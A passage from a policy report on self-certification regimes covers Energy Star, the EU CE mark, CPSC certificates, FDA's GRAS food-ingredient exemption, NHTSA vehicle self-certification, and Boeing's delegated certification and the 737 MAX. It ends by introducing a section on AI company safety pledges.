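In 2025, news broke that the EPA planned to eliminate the Energy Star label. Congress continued to fund the programme, providing at least $33 million for the EPA's share in the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). On 3 March 2026, the EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE) agreed to move the programme to DOE. They published a transition plan on 28 August, and the EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) gives July 2027 as the completion date. Supporters were hopeful about the move, and one pointed to DOE's success with a similar partnership on efficient buildings (Freedman, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, 2026).

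The transition plan acknowledges that the EPA has not worked on updating the product specifications since early 2025. Energy Star is supposed to pick out the more efficient products, and the agencies normally review a specification once labelled models reach a large share of the market, often about half. If the specifications stay the same while ordinary products improve, the label will become a weaker sign of superior efficiency each year, even if every labelled product passes its test. The EPA avoided this with most light bulbs and fittings by ending their specifications in December 2024, because efficient lighting had become normal. That also removed the category with the most failures, so a higher compliance rate in future would not necessarily mean that manufacturers had become more careful.

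### How a CE mark gets onto a product

The European Union lets the manufacturers of most phone chargers and many toys certify their own products, even though a badly made charger can kill someone, a far more serious harm than the money wasted by an inefficient refrigerator. The CE mark, printed on the product or its packaging, is the manufacturer's statement that the product meets all the EU laws that require the mark. It does not mean that the product has official approval or came from Europe.

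To use the CE mark, a manufacturer works out which laws apply, assesses the product's risks, and tests it or pays a laboratory to do so. The manufacturer then compiles a technical file with the design and test results, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the mark. It must usually keep the file for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Most manufacturers follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A product that meets these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

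Riskier products need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess them. These products include lifts, gas appliances, respirators and most medical devices above the lowest risk class. A toy maker can declare conformity alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the toy's risks. Otherwise, a notified body must examine a sample. Ordinary household electrical goods do not need a notified body for electrical safety. Clothes and most furniture do not carry the CE mark because no law requires it.

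Each member state's authorities carry out market surveillance. Under an EU regulation that has applied in full since July 2021, they can demand the technical file, enter business premises, buy samples under a false identity and order a product off the market. National law sets the penalties. For most CE-marked goods, a company inside the EU must be responsible for the paperwork, so that the authorities have someone to pursue when the manufacturer is outside the EU.

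### What European inspectors have found

Authorities report dangerous products to one another through Safety Gate. They sent 4,137 alerts in 2024, the most since the system began in 2003. Cosmetics, which do not carry the CE mark, were the largest category. Toys made up about 15 per cent of alerts and electrical appliances about 10 per cent. The record total could reflect more dangerous goods or more active inspectors, because the alerts are not measured as a rate.

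In December 2023 the European Chemicals Agency reported that inspectors from 26 countries had checked more than 2,400 consumer products for banned substances. About 18 per cent were illegal. The rate was 16 per cent for toys without electrical parts, often because of plastic softeners called phthalates. It was 52 per cent for electrical goods, including chargers, headphones and electrical toys, mostly because of lead in the solder, which neither buyers nor sellers can detect without a test.

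Inspectors in such campaigns target suspect goods, so the 52 per cent is not an estimate of the illegal share of all electrical goods in European shops. A product can also break the rules without being likely to hurt anyone. For example, a headphone cable with too much lead in its solder is mainly a hazard when someone throws it away.

Results for goods sold online are worse, but the samples are more selective. European consumer groups bought 250 products from online marketplaces, choosing types they thought might be risky, and reported in 2020 that 66 per cent failed safety tests. Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought just over 100 toys from third-party sellers on such sites and reported in 2024 that 80 per cent did not meet EU safety standards. Its members are established toy companies that compete with those sellers, so it had a reason to look for bad examples. Still, both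 results show that people who look for unsafe products on large marketplaces can find many of them.

Online sales also weaken the detection and penalties that make self-declaration workable. The European Commission counted 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024, about 12 million a day, and inspectors can open only a tiny fraction of them. When they find a dangerous toy, the seller may be a small firm abroad that can close its account and open another. The chance of detection and the penalty are then both close to zero, and a manufacturer that pays for tests has to compete with sellers that print the CE mark without testing.

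### American product certificates

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has safety rules for particular products, such as bicycles, mattresses and cots. An importer or domestic manufacturer must certify that a product meets the rules for it. For products meant for adults or general use, the company issues a General Certificate of Conformity, which it can base on its own tests or on what the law calls a reasonable testing programme.

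Congress made an exception for children's products in 2008, after companies recalled millions of toys the year before, many for lead paint. A laboratory accepted by the CPSC must now test products designed mainly for children 12 or younger, though the company still writes and signs the certificate. A manufacturer may own the laboratory if the CPSC is satisfied that the laboratory is protected from the manufacturer's influence. The company must have the product retested periodically and whenever it makes a change that could affect safety.

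For years, companies mostly kept these certificates in their own files. They had to produce one when the CPSC or customs officers asked, but the agency had no general collection to search. Under a rule the CPSC published in January 2025, most importers must file the certificate data electronically when goods arrive, starting on 8 July 2026. The requirement starts six months later for goods from foreign-trade zones. The data include the product, the safety rules it meets, where and when it was made and tested, and who tested it. The rule also covers small parcels. The EU plans a similar system for toys, with a digital product passport that customs officers will be able to check from August 2030.

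It is illegal for a company to issue a certificate it has reason to know is false. Civil penalties can reach $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. But the Consumer Product Safety Commission has mostly imposed large penalties on companies that failed to report a dangerous defect promptly, and a false certificate alone has rarely been the main issue in a major case. The agency has usually found it simpler to stop a shipment or seek a recall on the grounds that the product itself breaks a rule.

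Enforcement has also been sparse for the federal efficiency standards and certification requirements that appliances must meet separately from Energy Star. On 3 March 2026, the day it agreed to take over the Energy Star label, DOE sued the air-conditioner company Friedrich for alleged violations of those requirements. *DOE's Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, noted little public sign of enforcement in the previous 14 months.

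Electronic filing should make missing certificates much easier to find, because a computer can compare each shipment with the certificates on record. It will not by itself expose false certificates, since an importer can enter an invented test result as easily as GAO's investigators did. But the filing lists the laboratory, so an official who has doubts can ask it whether the test took place. Energy Star caught the ventilating fan by making this kind of check, and missed the air cleaner because it didn't make one.

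## Food ingredients that makers declare safe themselves

A company can often add a new ingredient to food sold in the United States without filing anything, whereas most American bicycle importers must now file safety certificate data. If the company concludes that experts generally recognise the ingredient as safe, it does not have to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most of the country's food, or tell the agency that the ingredient exists.

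In 1958, Congress began to require FDA approval for food additives but exempted substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS, for their intended use. Pew Charitable Trusts (2013), a research and policy organisation, described the exemption as meant for common food ingredients, but companies have since used it for much newer ones.

### From evidence to withdrawal

A company first gathers evidence that the ingredient is safe, either from scientific studies or from common use in food before 1958. According to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis from August 2026, the ingredient must meet the same standard as additives that need approval, a reasonable certainty of no harm. The data needed to establish safety must also be public, and qualified experts must generally accept that the ingredient is safe. On paper, this is stricter than the test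 for approval, because a company cannot rely on a secret study to establish safety.

To show that experts agree, the company can cite scientific reviews or reports from bodies such as the National Academies, or it can convene a panel. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2010), an audit of the whole system, the panelists can be the company's own staff or outsiders hired by the company or its consultants.

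The company can then start selling. It may also send the FDA a notice explaining its reasoning. The FDA estimates that a notice takes about 180 hours to prepare. At the $65.59 an hour it assumes for similar paperwork, that costs about $12,000, not counting any new studies. Many companies think this is worthwhile because some food manufacturers prefer or insist on ingredients that the FDA has reviewed.

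The FDA aims to reply within 180 days. It may write that it has no questions, which is not an approval, or that the notice gives an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion. The company can also withdraw the notice by asking the FDA to stop evaluating it. The table covers only human food and compares GAO's figures for notices received up to 2008 with the decisions the FDA has added since.

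| | Notices received 1998–2008 | Later decisions, to March 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No questions | 211 (79%) | 713 (81%) |
| Insufficient basis | 16 (6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Withdrawn | 41 (15%) | 162 (18%) |
| Total decided | 268 | 876 |

If the FDA has kept the same categories, it has almost stopped giving unfavourable answers. The steady flow of withdrawals suggests that many companies pull out before the agency can turn them down, though companies may also be sending better notices. FDA officials told GAO that they might suggest withdrawal to a company that did not answer their questions. They also met informally with companies before submission, and a company with weak evidence could then decide not to file.

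A company can keep selling the ingredient after an unfavourable answer from the FDA. To stop the sales, the agency has to act on the grounds that the ingredient is an unapproved additive. Companies resubmitted 16 of the early notices after withdrawing them. The figures do not show how many of the other ingredients went into food anyway.

### What the FDA could not know

GAO reported in 2010 that the FDA had no way to estimate how many safety determinations companies had made without telling it. One international food company said it made about five a year, usually for new uses of familiar substances. The FDA kept a database called Everything Added to Food in the United States, but acknowledged that it was incomplete.

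These gaps made it harder to investigate illness. A packaged meal may contain dozens of ingredients, and an investigator is unlikely to suspect one that the FDA has never heard of. The agency also could not work out people's total intake of a substance if several companies had put it in different foods. Outside scientists could petition the agency to reconsider an ingredient, but only if they knew someone was using it.

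FDA officials told GAO that GRAS substances generally posed little risk and that the law made companies responsible for determining which substances qualified. In 1997 the agency had announced that it would randomly audit the records of companies that sent it notices, but by 2010 it had not done so. It could not audit companies that sent no notices without first identifying them.

The usual estimate, from a 2011 study based on industry interviews and public documents, is that companies have introduced about 1,000 substances through undisclosed safety determinations. The FDA now assumes that the true figure, including animal food, is between 1,000 and 3,000. At the midpoint of 2,000, companies would have notified the agency of only about 40 per cent of their determinations. This percentage is rough because the upper figure is an assumption.

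Safe Harbor's membership list was full of errors, but Connolly could at least compare it with companies' websites. When a food company doesn't disclose a safety determination, outsiders cannot tell whether it did the work well, badly or at all. The company applies the safety threshold itself, as an AI developer does when it judges that a model is below a danger threshold. The food company also chooses the judges and may keep the result private. The public-data requirement does little to help, because people who don't know about a determination cannot check the data behind it.

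Private review does not have to be secret. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade group, has a standing panel of eight academics who fill in financial disclosure forms and do not know which company submitted a substance. By June 2009 the association had told the FDA about 2,648 safety determinations. The association chooses the panel, but the FDA and outside scientists can look at the results.

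GAO made six recommendations and lists four as implemented. In one of the four, GAO asked the FDA to monitor determinations through random audits or some other means, and the agency satisfied that recommendation in 2017 with guidance on how to document a determination. In the two that remain open, GAO asked the FDA to require companies to report their determinations and to re-examine older substances more systematically.

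### Who made the safety judgments

In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013) examined 451 safety determinations that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. They recorded who had made each one and applied conflict-of-interest criteria from a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health.

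An employee of the manufacturer made the judgment in 22 per cent of the notices, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made it in another 13 per cent. An expert panel selected by the manufacturer or its consultants made it in the remaining 64 per cent. None of the 451 judgments came from a standing panel chosen by a third party.

Neltner, who directed Pew's food additives project, told HealthDay that three-quarters of these panels included at least one of the same ten people, and that one person had served on 44 per cent of them. An expert who earns fees this way has some reason to avoid a reputation for rejecting ingredients.

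NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are 'ubiquitous' in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quoted an industry commentator who thought the critics should have been pleased that an eminent toxicologist served so often. Two food scientists had told GAO that few people are qualified for this work and that most of them inevitably have some tie to industry. These are fair points about expertise, but they do not explain why the company has to be the one that chooses the experts.

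The study shows that companies controlled who judged their ingredients, but the researchers did not test the ingredients or redo the safety assessments, so they did not establish that any judgment was wrong. The FDA had no questions about most of the notices it received in those years, which is some evidence that experts with conflicts of interest often reach defensible conclusions. But the sample contains only determinations that companies were willing to show the FDA. The undisclosed ones may well be worse, since a company with weak evidence has more reason to avoid review.

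FDA guidance from December 2022 advises companies to vet panel members for bias and keep records of the vetting. The FDA (2025) says companies do not send it those records. *Out of balance*, a follow-up study (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), concluded that the conflicts of interest had persisted.

### Tara flour

In 2022 the food company Daily Harvest sold a lentil and leek crumble containing tara flour, a protein-rich powder from the seeds of the tara plant. About 400 people reported adverse reactions, including stomach trouble and liver damage, and some went to hospital. Daily Harvest recalled the product that June.

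Food makers already used tara gum, a thickener made from the same seed. The gum has a well-established safety record, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Concludes that Tara Flour is Not GRAS* (2024), a post on a food law blog. But that record was not evidence that the flour was safe, because the gum comes from the endosperm, the seed's food store, and the flour comes from the germ.

Tara flour was first used in American food in 2021. The magazine article *Tara Flour Is an Unapproved Food Additive According to the FDA* reports that the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, found no sign that the FDA had reviewed the flour before people fell ill. With no notice on file, the public could not tell whether a company had assessed the flour and kept the result to itself or had never assessed it.

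The FDA evaluated the flour's legal status after the outbreak. In May 2024, almost two years after the recall, it announced that tara flour was not generally recognised as safe and was therefore an unapproved additive. Any food containing the flour counts as adulterated.

The FDA found no evidence that tara flour caused the outbreak that sickened 400 people, according to Baking Business' *FDA rules tara flour not safe in human food*. The agency ruled against the flour because there were too few data on its use in food and no history of safe use. A reviewer who asked for the evidence could have found both problems before the crumble went on sale.

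### The industry's defence

Food companies value the exemption largely for its speed. The law firm Haynes Boone says in *Your Review and Input Is Needed* that it gives them the flexibility to introduce novel ingredients. FDA review can be slow. The agency met its 180-day target for 79 per cent of the notices it received from 1998 to 2004, but for only 44 per cent of those from 2005 to 2008, excluding notices still pending. Officials blamed tight budgets and the loss of key staff.

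The FDA estimates that its proposed rule to make notices compulsory would cost about $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year over ten years, depending on how future costs are discounted. That is small for the food industry as a whole, but the agency expects the cost to exceed 3 per cent of annual revenue for small firms. It could not quantify the benefits because it lacked data on how much illness self-certified ingredients cause.

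The industry's best argument is its safety record, which older evidence partly supports. Between 1972 and 1982 an independent committee reviewed 422 GRAS substances for the FDA and questioned the safety of 35, or 8 per cent. For 30 of these it wanted more evidence. It had found no published research on carnauba wax, for example, which food makers had used since 1900. The FDA later affirmed 17 of the 35 as safe, including the wax. As of 2010, the agency had also never retracted a "no questions" letter.

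But the committee reviewed substances the FDA already knew about, and the letters cover only ingredients that companies disclosed. A lack of known harm is much weaker evidence of safety for undisclosed ingredients, because investigators would struggle to link an illness to one.

### The proposal to end undisclosed determinations

In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, directed the FDA to explore a rule that would stop companies from declaring their own ingredients safe. The rule that the FDA proposed on 11 August 2026 is milder. A company would still decide whether its ingredient is safe and choose the experts, but it would have to notify the FDA, which would publish the notice.

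Companies could keep selling an ingredient before they filed a notice and while the FDA reviewed it, according to *Self-GRAS No More?*, an analysis by the law firm AGG. This answers much of the industry's complaint about delay, but it also means people could still be eating an ingredient before anyone at the FDA had read about it.

For a limited period, a company could instead file a shorter form for ingredients already on sale. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes the form as essentially a notification of the facts and use of the substance. The FDA expects about 6,740 of these filings, roughly five times the number of full notices it has received since 1998. It would post them publicly, but posting would not mean it had reviewed the ingredient's safety.

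Writing for the advocacy group Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) criticised the proposal in *A Regulatory Mirage*. They cited media reports that FDA staff had warned the agency lacked the resources to carry it out. A trade association raised the same doubt because it feared that a backlog would keep products off the market (Nutritional Outlook, 2026).

The proposed sanction is weak too. If a company failed to notify, the FDA would consider this when deciding which ingredients to review first, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). But the agency would have to discover the ingredient before it could review it. A company that expected trouble might still choose not to notify, although its customers could check the public list and refuse to buy ingredients that weren't on it.

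In early December 2026 the rule was still only a proposal, and undisclosed safety determinations remained legal. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, was accepting comments until 9 December. Keller & Heckman's *FDA Announces Proposed Mandatory GRAS Notification Rule* (2026) reports that companies would have to comply about 20 months after a final rule is published. *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking*, in the trade magazine Food Processing, described a binding rule as unlikely before late 2028 or 2029, though it had also predicted that the proposal would come later than it did.

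A court might also strike the rule down. FDA officials told GAO in 2010 that they would need new authority from Congress to make notification compulsory, and opponents of the rule can now cite that statement. Senator Roger Marshall's Better Food Disclosure Act would give the FDA that authority. Under the bill, an ingredient would count as adulterated unless it was on an official list or met another of the bill's conditions, according to JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS*. The FDA could then act against an undisclosed ingredient without first showing that it was unsafe.

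## Cars and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FDA cannot inspect an ingredient it does not know about, but cars and airliners are much harder to hide. Each has a serial number and a registered owner, and investigators examine serious accidents. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, while Boeing's employees approve much of the company's work on the government's behalf. In both industries the regulator can demand records, stop sales and impose fines.

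### The label on the door frame

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for brakes, seat belts, airbags and other equipment, but it does not approve new models. The manufacturer decides what tests and engineering analysis it needs, then attaches a permanent label, usually in the driver's door frame, stating that the vehicle met all applicable federal safety standards on the date it was made. In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale.

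An American carmaker does not have to run the government's test, but it breaks the law if it certifies a car when, with reasonable care, it would have had reason to know the certificate was false. NHTSA warns manufacturers that running only the tests in its laboratory procedures may not ensure that a vehicle complies.

Under *49 C.F.R. § 554.4*, NHTSA can inspect a manufacturer's test data and examine vehicles at any stage from the factory to the road. It also buys new cars from dealerships and has contractors test them, so a carmaker cannot send in a specially prepared car the way a bulb manufacturer can send a good sample to an Energy Star certifier.

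NHTSA tests few cars. Between April 2024 and March 2025 it conducted 118 vehicle tests and 373 equipment tests, according to its *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*, which does not report the number of failures. Several hundred models are on sale in the United States and there are dozens of standards, so most combinations of model and standard go untested in any year. Still, one failed test may implicate every car built to the same design. The tests led to recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and items of equipment between 2022 and early 2025, according to NHTSA (2025).

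### Recalls and penalties

A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the law also covers safety defects. A manufacturer that finds a defect or a breach of a standard must tell NHTSA within five working days (some new laws place a similar duty on AI developers). It must then notify owners and fix the cars free of charge. In 2000, after tyre failures on Ford vehicles killed more than 200 people, Congress also required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on warranty claims, injuries and deaths.

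NHTSA (2026) separates the recalls it influenced, for instance by opening an investigation, from those that manufacturers began without its involvement.

| Vehicle recalls in 2025 | All | Influenced by NHTSA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety defect | 649 (21.8 million vehicles) | 86 (12.9 million) |
| Breach of a standard | 242 (7.5 million vehicles) | 16 (1.9 million) |
| Total | 891 (29.3 million vehicles) | 102 (14.8 million) |

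Manufacturers themselves began 226 of the 242 recalls for breaching standards, in effect admitting that their certification labels were wrong. Some of these breaches were minor, such as a misprinted tyre-pressure sticker. NHTSA influenced the other 16 recalls, which give a rough idea of how often cars fail its tests. If it ran about as many vehicle tests in 2025 as in 2024, at most about one in seven led to a recall.

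NHTSA was involved in only 11 per cent of all recalls, but these covered half of the recalled vehicles. Manufacturers may be slower to volunteer a recall when it will be expensive, or the agency may focus on problems that affect many cars.

Manufacturers reported repairing an average of 73 per cent of the vehicles in recalls begun in 2024. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), which audits the department's agencies, examined a random sample of 94 recalls from 2012 to 2016 and reported in 2018 that NHTSA did too little to check what manufacturers told it about recalls.

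In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $27,900 per violation and $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA's largest safety penalties have mostly been for late or incomplete reporting rather than false labels. In November 2024, for example, Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty for recalling cars with faulty rear-view cameras too slowly and giving the agency inaccurate recall information. Ford had to pay only $65 million immediately. NHTSA deferred $55 million and let Ford spend the other $45 million on improving its safety work. NHTSA has collected far more for breaches of fuel economy standards, over $1 billion in the eighteen months to May 2025.

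Private lawsuits are a second threat, because under federal law a company that meets a safety standard can still be sued for negligence or defective design. Injured people can demand compensation, and their lawyers can obtain internal documents and question engineers under oath. In the General Motors ignition switch case, this discovery process worked better than the regulator's investigation.

### The General Motors ignition switch

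In 2002 a General Motors engineer approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a jolt could switch off the engine while the car was moving, disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags (DOT OIG, 2016). In 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers remove heavy items from their key rings. The engineer approved a stronger switch in 2006 but kept the old part number, so GM's investigators later struggled to understand why older cars failed and newer ones did not.

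NHTSA missed the problem too. It had data on the defect as early as 2003, and in 2007 its staff considered investigating airbags that had not inflated but decided against it, according to the trade magazine Work Truck. Investigators eventually linked the switches to more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries.

The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer took apart old and new ignition switches and found that someone had changed the design. GM began its recall in February 2014, about ten months after the lawyer confronted the company's engineer with the difference, and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the fault.

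In May 2014 GM paid NHTSA $35 million, then the maximum, for failing to report the defect in time. The following year it agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle criminal charges. GM admitted that some of its staff knew by spring 2012 that the switch could stop airbags from inflating, and that it did not tell NHTSA for about twenty months. Prosecutors did not charge any individual employees.

The case against GM was about concealing a defect. Prosecutors did not accuse the company of lying on the door label, and a standard crash test, run with the ignition on, would not have revealed that a key could slip. Better certification might therefore have made no difference, but earlier disclosure, which the rules already required, would have saved lives.

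### Does self-certification work for cars?

The volume of recalls is the best argument that it does. Manufacturers report thousands of their own mistakes because concealment can cost far more than a recall. DOT OIG told the Senate that Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally hiding information about defects from NHTSA. By the deterrence calculation at the start of this report, GM's $35 million civil penalty was too small to matter much to a company of its size, so most of the deterrent came from the criminal case and the lawsuits.

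The recall figures cover only problems that someone found and reported, so it is harder to know how much the system misses. Traffic deaths fell from 43,230 in 2021 to an estimated 39,345 in 2024, according to *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (Behm, 2026), testimony by the department's deputy inspector general. But traffic deaths also depend on drinking, speeding and seat-belt use, so they are weak evidence of whether carmakers certify honestly.

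NHTSA's own checks have been weak for years. In 2021 DOT OIG found that the agency had no documented standard procedures for reviewing its contractors' test reports, and no standard process for checking the paperwork of importers who modify foreign cars to meet American standards. DOT OIG (2023) then audited the office that investigates defects and found that 26 of the 27 investigations it sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed their time targets, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Staff complained of limited resources and too much correspondence, and NHTSA wanted 26 more people for the office.

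Instead, NHTSA as a whole shrank. In 2025 its staff was set to fall from 772 to 555 after the Trump administration offered employees incentives to leave, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The budget request for the 2027 financial year would fund 544 full-time posts, compared with 782 in 2025. The agency opened 38 defect investigations in the year to March 2026, according to its *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*, down from an average of 49 a year in 2023 and 2024. It was still receiving more than 76,000 complaints a year.

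Government approval before sale would not necessarily work better than self-certification. The United States requires a government certificate for a car's emissions, though not for its safety. Regulators there and in Europe still approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software reduced pollution only during official tests. Researchers exposed the cheating after measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

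The claim that car self-certification works is mostly right when it comes to certifying that a car meets safety standards, because anyone can buy a car and test it, and manufacturers often correct their own mistakes. The claim is less convincing for defects known only inside the company, where the system relies on prompt disclosure, persistent lawyers and a regulator with enough staff to notice a pattern.

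### Who approves a Boeing aircraft

An airliner needs a type certificate, which covers the design, and an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the individual aircraft is safe to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the type certificate but delegates many of the decisions behind it, and it can also delegate the issuing of airworthiness certificates.

The Boeing employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf belong to a unit called the Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA. In the late 2010s it had about 1,500 members, who approved test plans and safety analyses. Many also had ordinary engineering jobs at the company. Under an earlier system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with its specialists. From 2009, Boeing chose most of these engineers itself, and they reported to Boeing managers within the unit.

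The FAA office that oversaw this work had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, or about one for every 32 ODA members. Their unit is formally an independent group within the company (FAA, 2026), but Boeing controlled the members' pay and careers.

### How MCAS passed review

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was an update of a 1960s design. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail.

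The first version of the software worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The new version could act on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly force the nose down in normal flight.

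Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, so Boeing did not classify the failure as catastrophic. A catastrophic classification would have required a design in which no single fault could cause a disaster. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without fully understanding how powerful the software had become.

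On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia after a faulty sensor set off MCAS. The FAA warned airlines but let the aircraft keep flying, although it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation (2026).

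In a February 2021 audit, DOT OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process handled new technology in an old model poorly, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. Gates (2021) wrote in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the audit's findings explain how the agency missed the software's flaws in 2015 and 2016.

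Unlike a company whose privacy certification had lapsed, Boeing had the required approvals, and hundreds of specialists had done the paperwork. But neither Boeing's authorised staff nor the FAA tested the assumption about pilots' reactions thoroughly enough.

### Pressure and withheld information

The House Transportation Committee's final report, published in September 2020 after an eighteen-month investigation, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the authorised staff knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. In December 2015 another authorised employee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing went ahead with the design.

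The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted among its authorised staff in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. Of the respondents, 39 per cent said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, because Boeing ran the survey itself, it knew about the problem before either crash.

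The pressure had a commercial reason. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX. A full explanation of MCAS might have led the FAA to require that training. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about MCAS's extension to low speeds. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which most was compensation to airlines and $243.6 million was a criminal fine. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

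The problems continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee reported in December 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The committee also thought senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. A manufacturer can therefore influence the officials who supervise its employees, as well as the employees themselves.

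### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act lets the FAA approve each new ODA member and requires the agency to provide members with advisers. It bars managers from interfering with members' work for the FAA and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must now examine a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating decisions on critical new design features.

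These changes address the 737 MAX findings quite closely, but Boeing still employs the people who approve its work. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit to reduce managers' influence, but that opportunities for retaliation remained, particularly in pay and furlough order. It also found that many employees did not understand Boeing's procedures for reporting safety concerns.

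### A panel with no bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole beside a row of seats. Everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets and put it back without the bolts, and nobody had recorded its removal. The board blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor.

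Delegated certification was not to blame for this accident. The FAA had taken back the issuing of 737 MAX airworthiness certificates in 2019, so its own inspectors were approving every aircraft when Boeing delivered this one in October 2023. A final inspection was unlikely to find missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall. Preventing the mistake required someone to watch the assembly or check the repair records.

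The FAA then spent six weeks auditing Boeing's production of the MAX. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, according to an FAA presentation seen by *The New York Times*. Its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, failed seven of 13. At Spirit, auditors saw mechanics check a door seal with a hotel key card. The mistake with the door panel was clearly not an isolated lapse. But the audits looked at particular manufacturing steps after a serious accident, so Boeing's failure rate of 37 per cent does not mean that a third of its aircraft were unsafe.

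In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations around the time of the accident. It also alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA had pressured an ODA member to approve a 737 MAX that the member believed did not meet standards. The FAA said this happened between September 2023 and February 2024, after Congress had made such interference illegal.

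### Boeing gets its certificates back

Two weeks later the FAA returned part of Boeing's authority. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. In 2022 the FAA had stopped Boeing from certifying 787s because of production problems. FAA (2025) said the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check that employees could report problems without retaliation. The FAA had also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025.

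On 17 July 2026 the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue the remaining airworthiness certificates, effective 20 July. It said that over eight months its inspectors and Boeing's had made comparable findings about production quality. Airways pointed out that the decision covers individual aircraft, not approval of the MAX or 787 designs. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA has also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47 a month.

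Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment because it let the FAA compare two sets of inspectors on aircraft from the same factory, but the result is limited as evidence. The FAA published no figures with its decision, and Boeing knew about the comparison, so its staff had good reason to be strict. Both groups also inspected aircraft at the end of the production line, where government inspectors had failed to catch the missing bolts in 2023.

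For that reason, moving inspectors to earlier stages could make flying safer even though Boeing now signs more of its own certificates. That depends on the FAA having enough inspectors to move. Behm told Congress in March 2026 that staff shortages made it hard for the agency to complete all its required inspections, and that a third of the inspector posts in the office overseeing United Airlines were vacant. He was discussing airline maintenance, not Boeing's factories. But if the Boeing office has similar shortages, the company will have regained its authority without the closer supervision that was supposed to justify it.

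## AI company pledges, 2023 to 2026

American law does not require a company to get a government certificate before releasing an AI model, whereas an airline cannot fly a Boeing aircraft without one, though a Boeing employee may sign it. For most of the time since 2023, the public has had only the companies' promises to rely on, made in joint pledges to governments and in the developers' own safety frameworks.

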